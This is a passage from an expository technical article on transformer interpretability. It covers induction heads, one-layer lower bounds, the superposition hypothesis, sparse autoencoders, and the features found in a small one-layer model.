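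The group also tested the mechanism with the eigenvalue statistic it had used to find copying heads. An induction head should copy the token it attends to, so its OV circuit should have mostly positive eigenvalues. It should also match equal tokens, so the table that compares the current token with the mark left by the first layer should have mostly positive eigenvalues too. All the induction heads scored near the positive extreme on both. This is real evidence even though the group picked these heads partly for their strong K-composition, because strong composition could also have come with negative or mixed eigenvalues.

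To find out which paths matter for prediction, the group ran the model several times on the same text, keeping the attention patterns from the first run. In the second run, the heads computed their outputs but did not add them to the stream, leaving only the direct path. In the third, each head added its saved output from the second run, which it had computed from the embeddings alone. A further run added the virtual heads in the same way. The drop in loss from one run to the next is the contribution of the paths just added.

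The virtual heads contributed little. Most of the heads' contribution came from individual heads acting on embeddings, and the second-layer heads mattered more than the first-layer ones. The group concluded that efforts to understand this model should start with the second-layer heads, though it expects virtual heads to matter more in larger models.

This measurement covers V-composition only. Because the attention patterns are frozen, an induction head keeps the pattern that the previous-token head made possible, and the measurement credits the induction head with the whole contribution. A first-layer head may therefore appear unimportant even when the second layer could not work without it. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) separates the first-layer heads' direct effect on the output from their effect through the second layer, using a two-layer model trained on an artificial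 task. With the second layer's attention patterns and values held at their normal settings, removing the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output lowered accuracy from 99.99% to 99.98%. By the end of training, the first-layer heads served almost entirely to supply input to the second layer. Earlier in training, they had also lowered the loss directly, perhaps through skip-trigrams.

### An abrupt change during training

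If induction heads are so useful, a model should get better at predicting text when they form. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues tested this in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) by following 34 transformers through training. They defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated random sequence. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one, and it must raise that token's logit. This definition let them score heads without reading the weights.

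"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. The first 50 tokens are enough for a model to identify the language and kind of document, so a lower loss at token 500 means the model is using the longer context.

In models with two or more layers, the drop in loss from position 50 to position 500 stayed below 0.15 nats until the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. (A nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural.) By 5 billion tokens it had reached about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training. A drop of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on geometric average. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed in the same window of training. The loss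 curve has a bump in that window, the only place where it isn't convex.

The one-layer model formed no induction heads, its loss curve had no bump, and its in-context learning never improved much. For small models, a second layer made little visible difference to the average loss until this window, when the loss curve first diverged from the one-layer model's.

Single tokens became easier or harder to predict in ways that fit an induction head. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the last token of " The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times, became much easier to predict during the window. The " Potter" in the first " Mrs Potter" became harder to predict, because both earlier instances of " Mrs" had been followed by " Dursley".

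Timing alone is weak evidence, since a one-layer model differs from deeper ones in many ways. Nearly all the models also saw the same training text in the same order, though the change still appeared when the researchers trained some small models on other data. They therefore altered the architecture at exactly the step where a single layer fails. In the altered model, the key at each position is a mixture of that position's own key and the key of the position before:

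new kⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

Each head has its own s, a number between 0 and 1 learned in training. When s is near 0, the key at B in "A B C A" is nearly the key of A. The value still comes from B, so a single head can find B and copy it. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and models with two or more layers developed it earlier than they did without the change.

This is much better evidence than the timing, because the altered model still has only one layer. The ordinary one-layer model lacked a key that depends on the preceding token. The alteration permits induction heads, but it also lets every head attend according to pairs of neighbouring tokens, so some of the improvement may come from other patterns that use such pairs.

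When Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small attention-only models, nearly all the in-context learning disappeared, from the start of the window to the end of training. Removing most other heads raised the measure of in-context learning, which is the difference between the model's loss at token 50 and at token 500. If a model gets worse at ordinary prediction, repetition in the text can reduce its loss by more, so this gap can widen even as the model gets worse overall. The researchers regard induction heads as the main source of in-context learning in small attention-only models, but they call the ablations only suggestive for small models with MLPs.

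*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* tracks composition scores during the training of a two-layer model in which two second-layer heads became induction heads. In the later stages, scores fell between these heads and the first-layer heads that did not become previous-token heads, so the circuit became more selective.

### A lower bound for one layer

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a one-layer model can do this task only if it is very large, however it is trained and whatever method it uses. In the paper's version of the task, the model reads n tokens. At each position, it must output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank if there was none.

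They measure the size of a model as hmp, the number of heads times the length of the vectors times the number of bits of precision in each number. The theorem states that a one-layer transformer that solves the task for texts of length n must have

hmp = Ω(n)

which means that its size must grow at least in proportion to n. An alphabet of three symbols is enough for this.

The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has a string of k bits, and Bob has a number between 1 and k. Alice sends Bob one message without knowing his number, and Bob must name the bit at that position in her string. Alice's message must have at least k bits. With fewer, there would be more strings than messages, so two strings would share a message. At a position where those strings differ, Bob would give the same answer for both and be wrong about one.

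Suppose Alice has 1, 0, 1 and Bob has the number 2. They write a text in which Bob's symbols alternate with Alice's bits. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and a 0 before every other, and a last question mark closes the text:

0 **1** ? **0** 0 **1** ?

Alice's bits are in bold. The second-to-last question mark comes just before Alice's second bit, so a model that solves the induction task outputs 0 at the end, which is the bit Bob wants.

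Now Alice and Bob compute that output together. At the final position, each head returns a weighted average of values:

(sum of weight × value) / (sum of weights)

Both sums run over all positions, and each term depends only on the token at one position and on the final question mark. Alice can therefore add up the terms for her own bits without knowing where Bob put his question mark, and Bob can add up his. Alice sends the average of her values and the logarithm of her total weight, and Bob combines them with his own sums. This takes about mp bits per head, or Chmp bits in all, where C is a constant. Bob can then compute the model's output, which gives him the bit he wanted. Alice must have sent at least k bits, and n = 2k + 1, so hmp is at least (n − 1)/(2C).

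The argument fails for two layers because Alice can no longer compute her sums alone. The first layer can add information about the preceding symbol, which is Bob's, to the position of each of her bits. The second layer's input at that position then depends on Bob's number. For alphabets of up to n symbols, two layers can solve the task with a fixed number of heads, vectors of fixed length and precision that grows only with log n. This is the exponential gap in the paper's abstract. When the text grows from a thousand tokens to a million, the minimum for one layer rises a thousandfold, while log n doubles.

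An MLP layer after the attention layer wouldn't help. The proof allows any function to turn the final vector into an answer, so it covers one-layer transformers with an MLP of any width. The bottleneck is how much information attention can bring to one position.

But the theorem describes how the required size grows with the length of the text, and it may rule out nothing at the lengths small models handle. A model with 12 heads, vectors of 768 numbers and 16 bits of precision has a size of 147,456 in the theorem's units. For a text of 511 tokens, Alice has only 255 bits to send. Even with symbols from a vocabulary of 50,000, she would have only about 4,000. The theorem's setting allows a crude one-layer solution for such a text. The vector has enough entries to give each position its own, so a head that attends equally to all positions can write the whole text into the final vector, and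 the decoding function can then look up the answer. In a real transformer the MLP would have to do this lookup, and there is no sign that training would find such a solution. Sanford and colleagues mention earlier experiments by Bietti and others, who found it hard to train one-layer transformers on a version of the task but succeeded with two layers.

The theorem also assumes a model must give the right answer on every possible text, including random strings in which any symbol may be the one needed. Ordinary text is far more predictable, so a one-layer model can guess "nes" after "Israel" and "K" without knowing what followed the last "K". How much the model loses on real text by having no induction heads has to be measured, and the gap between 0.15 and 0.4 nats does not follow from the theorem.

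### Sharper bounds and deeper models

Besides the induction task, *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) lists such a bound for Dyck languages, the sets of correctly nested brackets. No single-layer transformer can recognise them if its size grows more slowly than the length of the text.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) reports a gap of a different scale for depth-first search, which follows one path through a network of nodes as far as it goes before turning back. On dense directed graphs with N nodes, one layer needs a size, again measured as heads times width times precision, of at least order N², while two layers can do it with order N log N per layer. The paper states that it does not claim a separation in the number of parameters or in running time. The same caution applies to Sanford and colleagues, whose measure does not count the functions that compute queries, keys,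 values and answers.

Bounds of this kind also depend on limited precision, since a number with unlimited digits could encode an entire text. *InfoFlow* (2026) instead examines how many parameters a model needs for a given approximation error. For its task, a two-layer model with one head per layer can reach an error of ε with on the order of 1/ε parameters. For one layer, the proof constructs two inputs whose correct outputs differ by 4ε but whose representations after attention differ only by order εᵏ⁺¹. The rest of the model would have to magnify that difference.

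*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) notes that the older methods can't prove that a given number of heads is too few to compute a function, however wide and precise the heads are. *Transformer Heads Looking for Order* (2026) proves such a result for one head. It shows that a one-layer model with two heads can compute ORDERED, a yes-or-no function of a string of bits, at every length, and that no one-layer model with a single head can.

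Going beyond two layers does not always help. An ordinary induction head matches one token, but a head of order k matches the last k tokens. After "in the house", for example, a head of order 3 gives more weight to an earlier "in the house" than to an earlier "house" preceded by other words. Earlier work showed that three layers with one head each are enough to implement such a head for every k, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough.

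Other tasks do need more layers, such as function composition, in which each step looks up an entry that the next step needs. If a text lists everyone's mother and everyone's employer, finding the employer of Ann's mother takes two steps, and longer chains take more. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves that for any fixed number of layers L, there is a task of this kind that L layers can solve only with a number of parameters polynomial in the length of the text, while L + 1 layers can solve it with a power of the logarithm of that length.

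*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) uses logic to derive a similar hierarchy. C-RASP is a simple programming language whose programs correspond to transformers of a certain kind. For every depth k, programs of depth k can solve some problem that programs of depth k − 1 cannot. The researchers also trained transformers on problems with particular sequential dependencies, and the depth at which the models succeeded closely matched the prediction. Results about what is possible in principle rarely have such support from training. However, these problems were designed to need a known number of steps, and nobody knows how many steps ordinary prose needs.

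## How are neurons split into features?

Holding the attention weights fixed turns each logit of an attention-only model into a sum with one contribution per token. An MLP layer adds a ReLU for every neuron. The same method still works on a single text if we run the model once, note which neurons are above zero, and hold that pattern fixed too. But another text switches on a different set of neurons, and each set has its own table of token contributions. With 512 neurons there are up to 2⁵¹² such sets, too many to study one by one, so an account that covers all texts needs parts that a person can understand one at a time. This is why Bricken and colleagues describe even so small a model as one that "we profoundly don't understand".

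Neurons seem like natural candidates for features because the ReLU acts on each neuron's value separately, so rotating the neuron activations would change what the layer computes. In the residual stream, by contrast, no single entry has a special role. One could rotate every vector in the stream, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and get the same predictions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a set of axes like the neurons a privileged basis. Such a basis makes features more likely to line up with single neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

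### Neurons that respond to several things

Neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and those that respond to a single thing monosemantic. In the 512-neuron model, one polysemantic neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. A reader can't tell from an activation of 2 on this neuron which of the four is present. The neuron also pushes the logits in the same proportions whether the text is Korean or a citation, so other neurons have to correct for that.

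Polysemanticity is easy to miss. Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons look monosemantic if you read only the passages that activate them most, but respond to other things at lower activation levels. Barez and colleagues include a causal test in their definition, under which a neuron is polysemantic if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and changing its activation affects the model's behaviour on both.

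*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces this observation in machine learning to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues on "multifaceted" neurons, and cites earlier discussion of the possibility in 1981 work by Geoffrey Hinton. Neuroscientists call the same thing mixed selectivity.

### The superposition hypothesis

One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, under which the model stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap slightly. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions but vastly more nearly perpendicular ones, because their number grows exponentially with the dimension for any small fixed overlap. Two random unit vectors in 512 dimensions typically have a dot product of only about 0.04 in magnitude. If thousands of features share 512 neurons in this way, most neurons must take part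 in many features.

Because the features' directions overlap, reading a feature by taking the dot product with its direction also picks up a little of every other active feature, an error known as interference. Interference is small if few features are active at once, and Elhage and colleagues think this is the usual case in language. They point out that most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King and aren't part of a clause about music.

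Sparsity also limits how far the exponential count applies. If every feature is active on a fixed share of tokens, storing twice as many features makes twice as many active at once. Elhage and colleagues use results from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, to argue that the number of features can then grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, with more features per dimension when features are rarer.

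A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Even in these networks, random starting weights can put several features on the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that favours sparse activations can keep them there. To demonstrate superposition, the paper requires evidence of overlapping directions and of more recoverable features than dimensions, with a stated method of recovery. A list of neuron labels doesn't provide evidence of either. Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

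### A network with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Elhage and colleagues built a small network around features of their own making. Its input x is a list of n numbers, each the strength of one feature. Each number is 0 with probability S, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

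h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i, and the network uses the same column to read the feature back. Training lowers the weighted squared error Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Without the ReLU, the network keeps the m most important features, puts them at right angles and drops the rest. With the ReLU, it does the same when the features are nearly always active, but it can store more of them when they are sparse. In one experiment with five features and two dimensions, the network stored two features when the data were dense. At S = 0.8 it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions, and at S = 0.9 it stored all five as a pentagon.

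A smaller case shows why the ReLU matters. Put three features into two neurons, which in this network can take negative values, and give them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). These lie 120 degrees apart, and the dot product of any two is −0.5. With b at zero, the network gives:

| Active features | Two neurons | Before the ReLU | Read back |
|---|---|---|---|
| First at 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
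| First and second at 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| First at 1, second at 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| All three at 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The model recovers a single active feature exactly, because the interference on the other two is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. When two features are active at strength 1, the model recovers each at half strength. If one of the two is much weaker than the other, the model outputs zero for it, and if all three are active and equally strong, it outputs zero for all of them.

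This arrangement is worthwhile only if features coincide rarely enough. Let each feature be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the others. Exactly two features are active with probability 3p²(1 − p), which gives a squared error of 0.5, and all three are active with probability p³, which gives a squared error of 3. The expected error is therefore 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The alternative is to give two features a neuron each and always guess p for the third, which has an expected error of p − p². The two expected errors are equal at p = 1/3. At p = 0.5, the triangle's expected error is 0.56, compared with 0.25 for the alternative. At p = 0.01, it is 0.00015, compared with 0.0099, or about 65 times smaller.

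Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31, so positive interference is unavoidable. The network learns a slightly negative bias b, so that the ReLU also removes small positive readings, and longer feature vectors to compensate for what b subtracts.

### From one arrangement to another

In the three-feature example, the better arrangement changes abruptly at p = 1/3, where the two loss curves cross. Elhage and colleagues found similarly abrupt changes in trained networks. With two features and one dimension, the network ignored the second feature, stored it opposite the first, or gave it the whole dimension, depending on how sparse the features were and how important the second was relative to the first. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) assigns each feature a capacity between 0 and 1, and the capacities can't add up to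 more than the number of dimensions. In that analysis, many features get a full dimension or nothing, depending on how much they matter to the loss, so a network need not put all its features in superposition.

In larger networks, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature had. They divided the squared length of the feature's vector by the sum of the squared projections of all the feature vectors, including its own, onto its direction. For the triangle, this gives 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. The measured values clustered at a few fractions: 3/4 for features arranged as a tetrahedron, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs and 2/5 for pentagons. The features formed small groups, each at right angles to the others, so a feature interfered only with members of its own group. The researchers suspect that this neat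 geometry is at least partly specific to their toy model.

Features in real text vary in importance and are not independent. When two features often occurred together, the network tended to represent them at right angles. When they never occurred together, it tended to represent them in opposite directions, because they could share a dimension without interfering. This is consistent with the neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean, since a given token rarely belongs to more than one of the four.

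The experiments so far concern storage. The two neurons of the triangle have no ReLU, which makes them more like a residual stream than an MLP layer. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another network, with a ReLU on the hidden neurons, to output the absolute value of each input feature. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), two neurons can do this exactly for one feature, and 40 neurons can do it for 20. The network had 40 neurons and 100 features. When 30% of the features were active at a time, each neuron handled a single feature. At 1%, most neurons still did, but some handled several unimportant features. At 0.1%, all of them were highly polysemantic, and the computation was only approximate. Still, the result shows that a network can learn to compute on features in superposition, which must be possible if the hypothesis is to explain an MLP layer.

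Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results. Redwood also found that replacing the ReLU with a different activation function moved the boundaries between the arrangements considerably. There is good evidence that superposition can occur, but the toy model can't predict how much of it a particular language model contains. Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

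### Recovering features with a sparse autoencoder

If a trained model uses superposition, researchers have to recover its features from its neurons. Bricken and colleagues turned to this after they tried to train models without superposition but didn't get cleanly interpretable neurons.

There are more unknowns than measurements. Even when the three directions of the triangle are known, the neuron values (1, 0) could come from strengths of 1, 0 and 0, or 2, 1 and 1, or in general 1 + t, t and t, because equal amounts of all three features cancel. The strengths sum to 1 + 3t, so choosing the smallest sum gives t = 0, the sparse answer. In a real model the directions are also unknown, and finding both them and the strengths is called dictionary learning.

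A sparse autoencoder approaches it with a small network. With **a** for the list of 512 activations, the encoder estimates the strengths **f** and the decoder rebuilds the activations from them:

**f** = ReLU(W_e(**a** − **b**_d) + **b**_e)

**â** = W_d **f** + **b**_d

For a dictionary of 4,096 features, W_e has 4,096 rows, one to detect each feature, and W_d has 4,096 columns, one direction per feature. The constant **b**_d is a baseline that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. Training minimises the average of

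‖**a** − **â**‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

over many activation vectors. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, called the L1 penalty, is what makes the features sparse, and λ sets its weight. Counting the active features would be a more direct penalty, but the count doesn't change when a strength changes slightly, so it gives gradient descent nothing to follow.

Bricken and colleagues fix the length of every decoder column at 1. Otherwise, as Barez and colleagues explain, the autoencoder could halve every strength and double every column's length, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or switching off any feature.

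The L1 penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths, an effect called shrinkage. If one feature has a true strength of 1 and no others are active, training minimises (1 − f)² + λf, where f is the estimated strength. The minimum is at f = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the estimate is 0.9. Several later designs avoid shrinkage. For example, a Top-k autoencoder has no L1 penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each input.

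Bricken and colleagues let the encoder and decoder have different weights, although many autoencoders use one matrix for both. They found that features with similar decoder directions had encoder weights that were further apart, which helps the encoder avoid mistaking one feature for another. The decoder still needs each feature's actual direction to rebuild the activations. Neel Nanda's replication on another one-layer model also found that the two sets of weights differed, with a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder weights.

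The training data came from 40 million passages, with 250 tokens sampled from each. The autoencoder was trained on 8,192 activation vectors per step for a million steps, about 8 billion in all, with no repeats. The group found that more data made the features sharper and easier to interpret.

During training, some features die, meaning they stop responding to any input. A feature whose encoder output is below zero on every input gets no gradient from the ReLU, so ordinary training cannot revive it. Barez and colleagues put the share of dead features in a poorly tuned autoencoder at 10 to 50%. Bricken and colleagues revive them by resampling. After 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 steps, they find features that have been inactive for the last 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activation vectors. They then measure the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 inputs and draw one input for each dead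 feature, with probability proportional to the square of the loss, which favors inputs the current dictionary reconstructs poorly. The dead feature takes that input as its new direction. Its encoder weights point the same way but are a fifth as long as those of an average live feature, so at first it responds weakly and has little effect on the others. Resampling worked better than leaving dead features alone or giving them new random weights, though it still caused sudden jumps in the loss.

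### Why a stronger algorithm might find too much

Older dictionary-learning methods solve a separate optimisation problem for each activation vector, and they can be better at recovering feature strengths. In the triangle example, when the first two features are both active at 1, the neurons hold (0.5, 0.87), and the network recovers strengths of only 0.5 and 0.5. A search for the non-negative strengths with the smallest sum that reproduce (0.5, 0.87) exactly correctly finds 1, 1 and 0. No single matrix followed by a ReLU can recover the right strengths for every input with one or two active features.

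That extra power is a problem for interpretability. The search recovered strengths that are implicit in the two neurons but that a network couldn't read in one step. A description of what the model does shouldn't include features that only the analyst can extract. Bricken and colleagues note that exact sparse recovery is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case) and that the neural network certainly isn't doing it. They expect a sparse autoencoder to be about as good as the model at recovering features, because it is built much like an MLP layer. They also chose it because it scales to billions of activation vectors.

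The encoder only roughly matches the power of the part of the model that reads the MLP activations. In a one-layer transformer, those activations go through a linear map and then the softmax, with no further layer of ReLUs. The encoder does have a ReLU, so it can filter out interference in a way that the model's output matrices can't. Limiting the encoder's power makes it less likely to find features the model can't use, but doesn't rule them out. One can check for them by testing whether each feature has a sensible effect on the logits.

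### Judging a decomposition

Bricken and colleagues set three criteria for a decomposition, which concern when each feature is active, how it affects the output, and how much of the MLP layer the features explain together. A description of a feature has to hold on varied text, including examples written to test it. With a decomposition that meets all three, researchers could monitor a model for a particular feature, or change the model's behaviour predictably by changing a feature's strength.

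No single number measures how good a dictionary is. Low reconstruction error isn't enough, because a dictionary with one feature per neuron reconstructs the activations perfectly but leaves the polysemantic neurons unchanged. Sparsity isn't enough either, since a dictionary whose features are always off is perfectly sparse but reconstructs nothing. Bricken and colleagues hoped to combine the two by measuring the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data, on the theory that the best dictionary gives the shortest description. This measure didn't generally agree with how interpretable the features seemed. Runs with hundreds of features active at a time could score better than sparser ones because their reconstruction error was lower.

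Loss recovered is a more relevant measure. It is the share of the layer's contribution to prediction that survives reconstruction. If the model's loss is 3.0 normally, 3.5 with the MLP layer zeroed and 3.1 with the reconstructed activations, the autoencoder recovers 0.4 of 0.5, or 80%. But the rest of the model was trained with the MLP layer in place, so zeroing the layer may do unusual damage and make any reconstruction look good. For this reason, the group thinks its percentages are overestimates. In informal experiments, it reached similarly high percentages by training a transformer with a small MLP layer from scratch.

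Interpretability scores have a different weakness. When a language model described features and then used the descriptions to predict where the features would be active, the median score was higher for the transformer with shuffled weights than for the trained one. The shuffled model has many single-token features, which are easy to describe and predict. The trained model scored higher when a human did the scoring and also considered the features' effects on the logits. But human scoring is slow, and in Bricken and colleagues' study, one of the authors did it.

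Later benchmarks have not produced an agreed measure either. Barez and colleagues report that the ranking of autoencoder designs depends on the metric, and that a better balance of sparsity and reconstruction error doesn't reliably improve results in practice. Bricken and colleagues relied on reconstruction error, the share of tokens on which each feature was active, trials on toy models, and reading the features by hand. Even reading by hand could mislead, since some features that made no sense at first did on closer inspection.

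## What was found in the 512-neuron model?

Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders of several sizes on their one-layer transformer and on a second one that differed only in its random starting weights. The smallest autoencoder had 512 features, one for each neuron, and the largest had 131,072.

Most of the published results concern a dictionary of 4,096 features from the first transformer. In a sample of 100 million tokens, 168 of these features were never active, and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. The group excluded both kinds from its analysis, leaving 3,636 features.

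### The Arabic-script feature

One feature is active on text in Arabic script, including Farsi and Urdu. To test that description on millions of tokens, the group needed a measure of Arabic script that a computer could work out from the text alone. It used the logarithm of

P(s | Arabic script) / P(s)

where s is a short string ending at the token in question. By Bayes' rule this ratio equals P(Arabic script | s) / P(Arabic script), which is easy to estimate because Arabic characters have their own range of character codes. About 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script. With that figure as P(Arabic script), a string of Arabic letters gets a ratio of 1/0.0013, or about 770, and a score of 6.6. For a string that contains any other character, the group replaces the 1 with 10⁻¹⁰, and the score is about −16.

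By this measure, 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active are in Arabic script, over 600 times Arabic script's share of the text. The figure rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. Weak activations have little effect on the logits, but they may still indicate that the autoencoder found a direction at a slight angle to the correct one.

The feature also misses some Arabic. It is inactive on the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", which activates a different feature. The tokeniser splits many Arabic letters into two tokens, and the feature responds only to the second. A third feature responds to the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and the script measure (cut off at zero) is 0.74.

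To see how the feature affects the output, the group first computed its logit weights, the fixed amounts by which it raises or lowers each token's logit. Most are close to zero, but a small cluster far above zero belongs to Arabic characters and the tokens that begin them. These weights could overstate the feature's influence if, for example, other features already made those tokens very unlikely wherever this one is active. So the group also ablated the feature on real passages. The tokens in Arabic script became less likely, and the only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that other scripts also use.

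Bricken and colleagues also tried the opposite intervention. They gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, a text with an obvious continuation, and held the feature at the highest value it had reached in the data. They report that the model then produced Arabic text.

The Arabic feature is more interesting because the autoencoder does not seem to have simply copied it from one neuron. Among the 20 passages that most strongly activate each of the 512 neurons, the group found only one in Arabic script. The feature's direction is a list of 512 numbers whose squares add up to 1, so a feature that was just one neuron would have a single nonzero entry of 1 or −1. This one has 27 entries with a magnitude of at least 0.1, and the three largest in magnitude are negative. The neuron whose activation correlates best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is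 only a small part.

The second transformer also has an Arabic-script feature, and the two features' activations have a correlation of 0.91. Their logit weights have a correlation of only 0.23, although both features strongly raise the logits of Arabic tokens. Most of the vocabulary is not Arabic, and the two features' small weights on those other tokens look like unrelated noise. The group suspects that these weights would ideally be zero, but that overlap with other features makes this impossible.

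The group ran similar tests on three more features. Base64, in the last row, is a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols.

| Feature | Correlation with its computed measure | Correlation with its counterpart in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

A low figure in the middle column can come from a flaw in the measure. The DNA measure accepts only the letters A, T, C and G, so it rejects "TGG AGT", which contains a space. When the group read a sample of the cases where the feature and the measure disagreed, the feature was nearly always right. The group attributes the low figure for base64 to a measure that is too broad, because it also picks up hexadecimal numbers, which have their own feature.

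### The typical feature

Bricken and colleagues chose these four features because a computer can recognise their subjects. No simple formula can identify text about fantasy games, for example, so they relied on human and automated ratings for the rest of the dictionary.

Adam Jermyn, a co-author, scored features and neurons without being told which were which. He rated 412 separate ranges of activation from 162 of them, to avoid judging them only by their strongest examples. He scored each range out of 14, based on his confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the active tokens and the tokens whose logits rose. The median range of a feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis about it. One person's taste is unlikely to explain so wide a gap, but the blinding was probably imperfect, because someone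 who has worked on the project knows what a polysemantic neuron looks like.

For a larger sample, the group used Claude, Anthropic's language model. Claude read 49 examples for each feature and wrote a short description. It then predicted the feature's activation on 60 examples of nine tokens each, in a new session where it was given only the description and worked demonstrations from other features. Its predictions were clearly better for features than for neurons.

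The group had deliberately filled much of that test with passages on which the feature was active, whereas most features are almost never active in ordinary text. When the group reweighted the examples to match real frequencies, many features scored close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 10,000 and its description wrongly fits one token in 100. Among a million tokens, the description picks out at most 100 correctly and about 10,000 wrongly. The group reasonably objects that the reweighted score favours descriptions of what a feature does *not* respond to. But a description that summarises a feature well can still be too inaccurate at detecting it to be useful for monitoring a model.

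In a second automated test, Claude used a feature's description to judge whether each of 100 tokens was likely to come next when the feature was active. Half of the tokens had high logit weights and half were random. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. It had seen each feature's ten highest tokens before writing the description, which may explain part of its success. But it had seen the same information for neurons, so this does not explain the 16-point difference.

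### What the shuffled weights reveal

The activation test has a more serious weakness, because the transformer with shuffled weights got a higher median score than the trained one. After shuffling, every token still has its own vector, so the activations carry information about which token is present, and an autoencoder can recover it.

The group called a feature "single-token" if its 20 strongest examples all peaked on the same token. Such features are easy to describe and predict. The shuffled model had more of them, and they were purer, often responding to the same token even at their weakest. Among the remaining features, the trained model's scored higher than the shuffled model's, which scored about as well as polysemantic neurons.

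The shuffled model scored 50% on the output test, as expected, because its output weights are random. The test is informative because only training could connect a feature's output to its description. A good automated score for activations is weak evidence that a dictionary has found anything the model computes. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that similar scores often fail to separate trained from random models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

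### The same features in the second model

Bricken and colleagues matched each feature in the main dictionary with the feature in the second transformer's dictionary whose activations were most similar. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the two transformers' neurons in the same way. A feature may lack a good match because the two transformers learned different things, or because the two autoencoders divided the same thing differently.

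Features with similar activations can have different logit weights. In the most extreme case, two features from different models had an activation correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights were negatively correlated. Both respond mainly to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citation codes, and both predict the full stop that follows it. No other token has a high weight in either model. The remaining weights are for tokens that would not appear after "pone" anyway, so their values don't affect the loss.

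The group therefore devised a measure that ignores such weights, multiplying the feature's activation at each position by its logit weight for the token that actually came next. By this measure, features with similar activations mostly did help predict the same tokens.

Some features also resemble neurons in other models. Anthropic had previously found neurons for base64, hexadecimal numbers and text in capitals in one-layer transformers with a different activation function, and the dictionaries here contain a feature for each. This extends the result from the second transformer only a little, because the two kinds of model have much in common.

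### Feature splitting

The 512-feature dictionary has one base64 feature, which seems to be active on every token of a base64 string. The 4,096-feature dictionary has three that together cover the same tokens, and the 16,384-feature dictionary has many more. The group calls this feature splitting.

Two of the three features are easy to tell apart, since one responds more to letters and the other to digits. Separating them is useful to the model because of how the tokeniser handles digits. It normally merges neighbouring digits, so "8" followed by "9" becomes the single token "89", and a lone "8" is unlikely to be followed by another digit token. The digit feature has much lower logit weights for digits than the letter feature does, but otherwise the two predict largely the same tokens.

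The third feature followed no obvious rule. The group's first clue was that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. The examples that activated it most strongly contained stretches that decode into ordinary characters, while none of the strongest examples for the other two features did. Nobody had thought to look for a feature that separates encoded text from other encoded data, which is a good argument for a method that doesn't need a list of concepts in advance.

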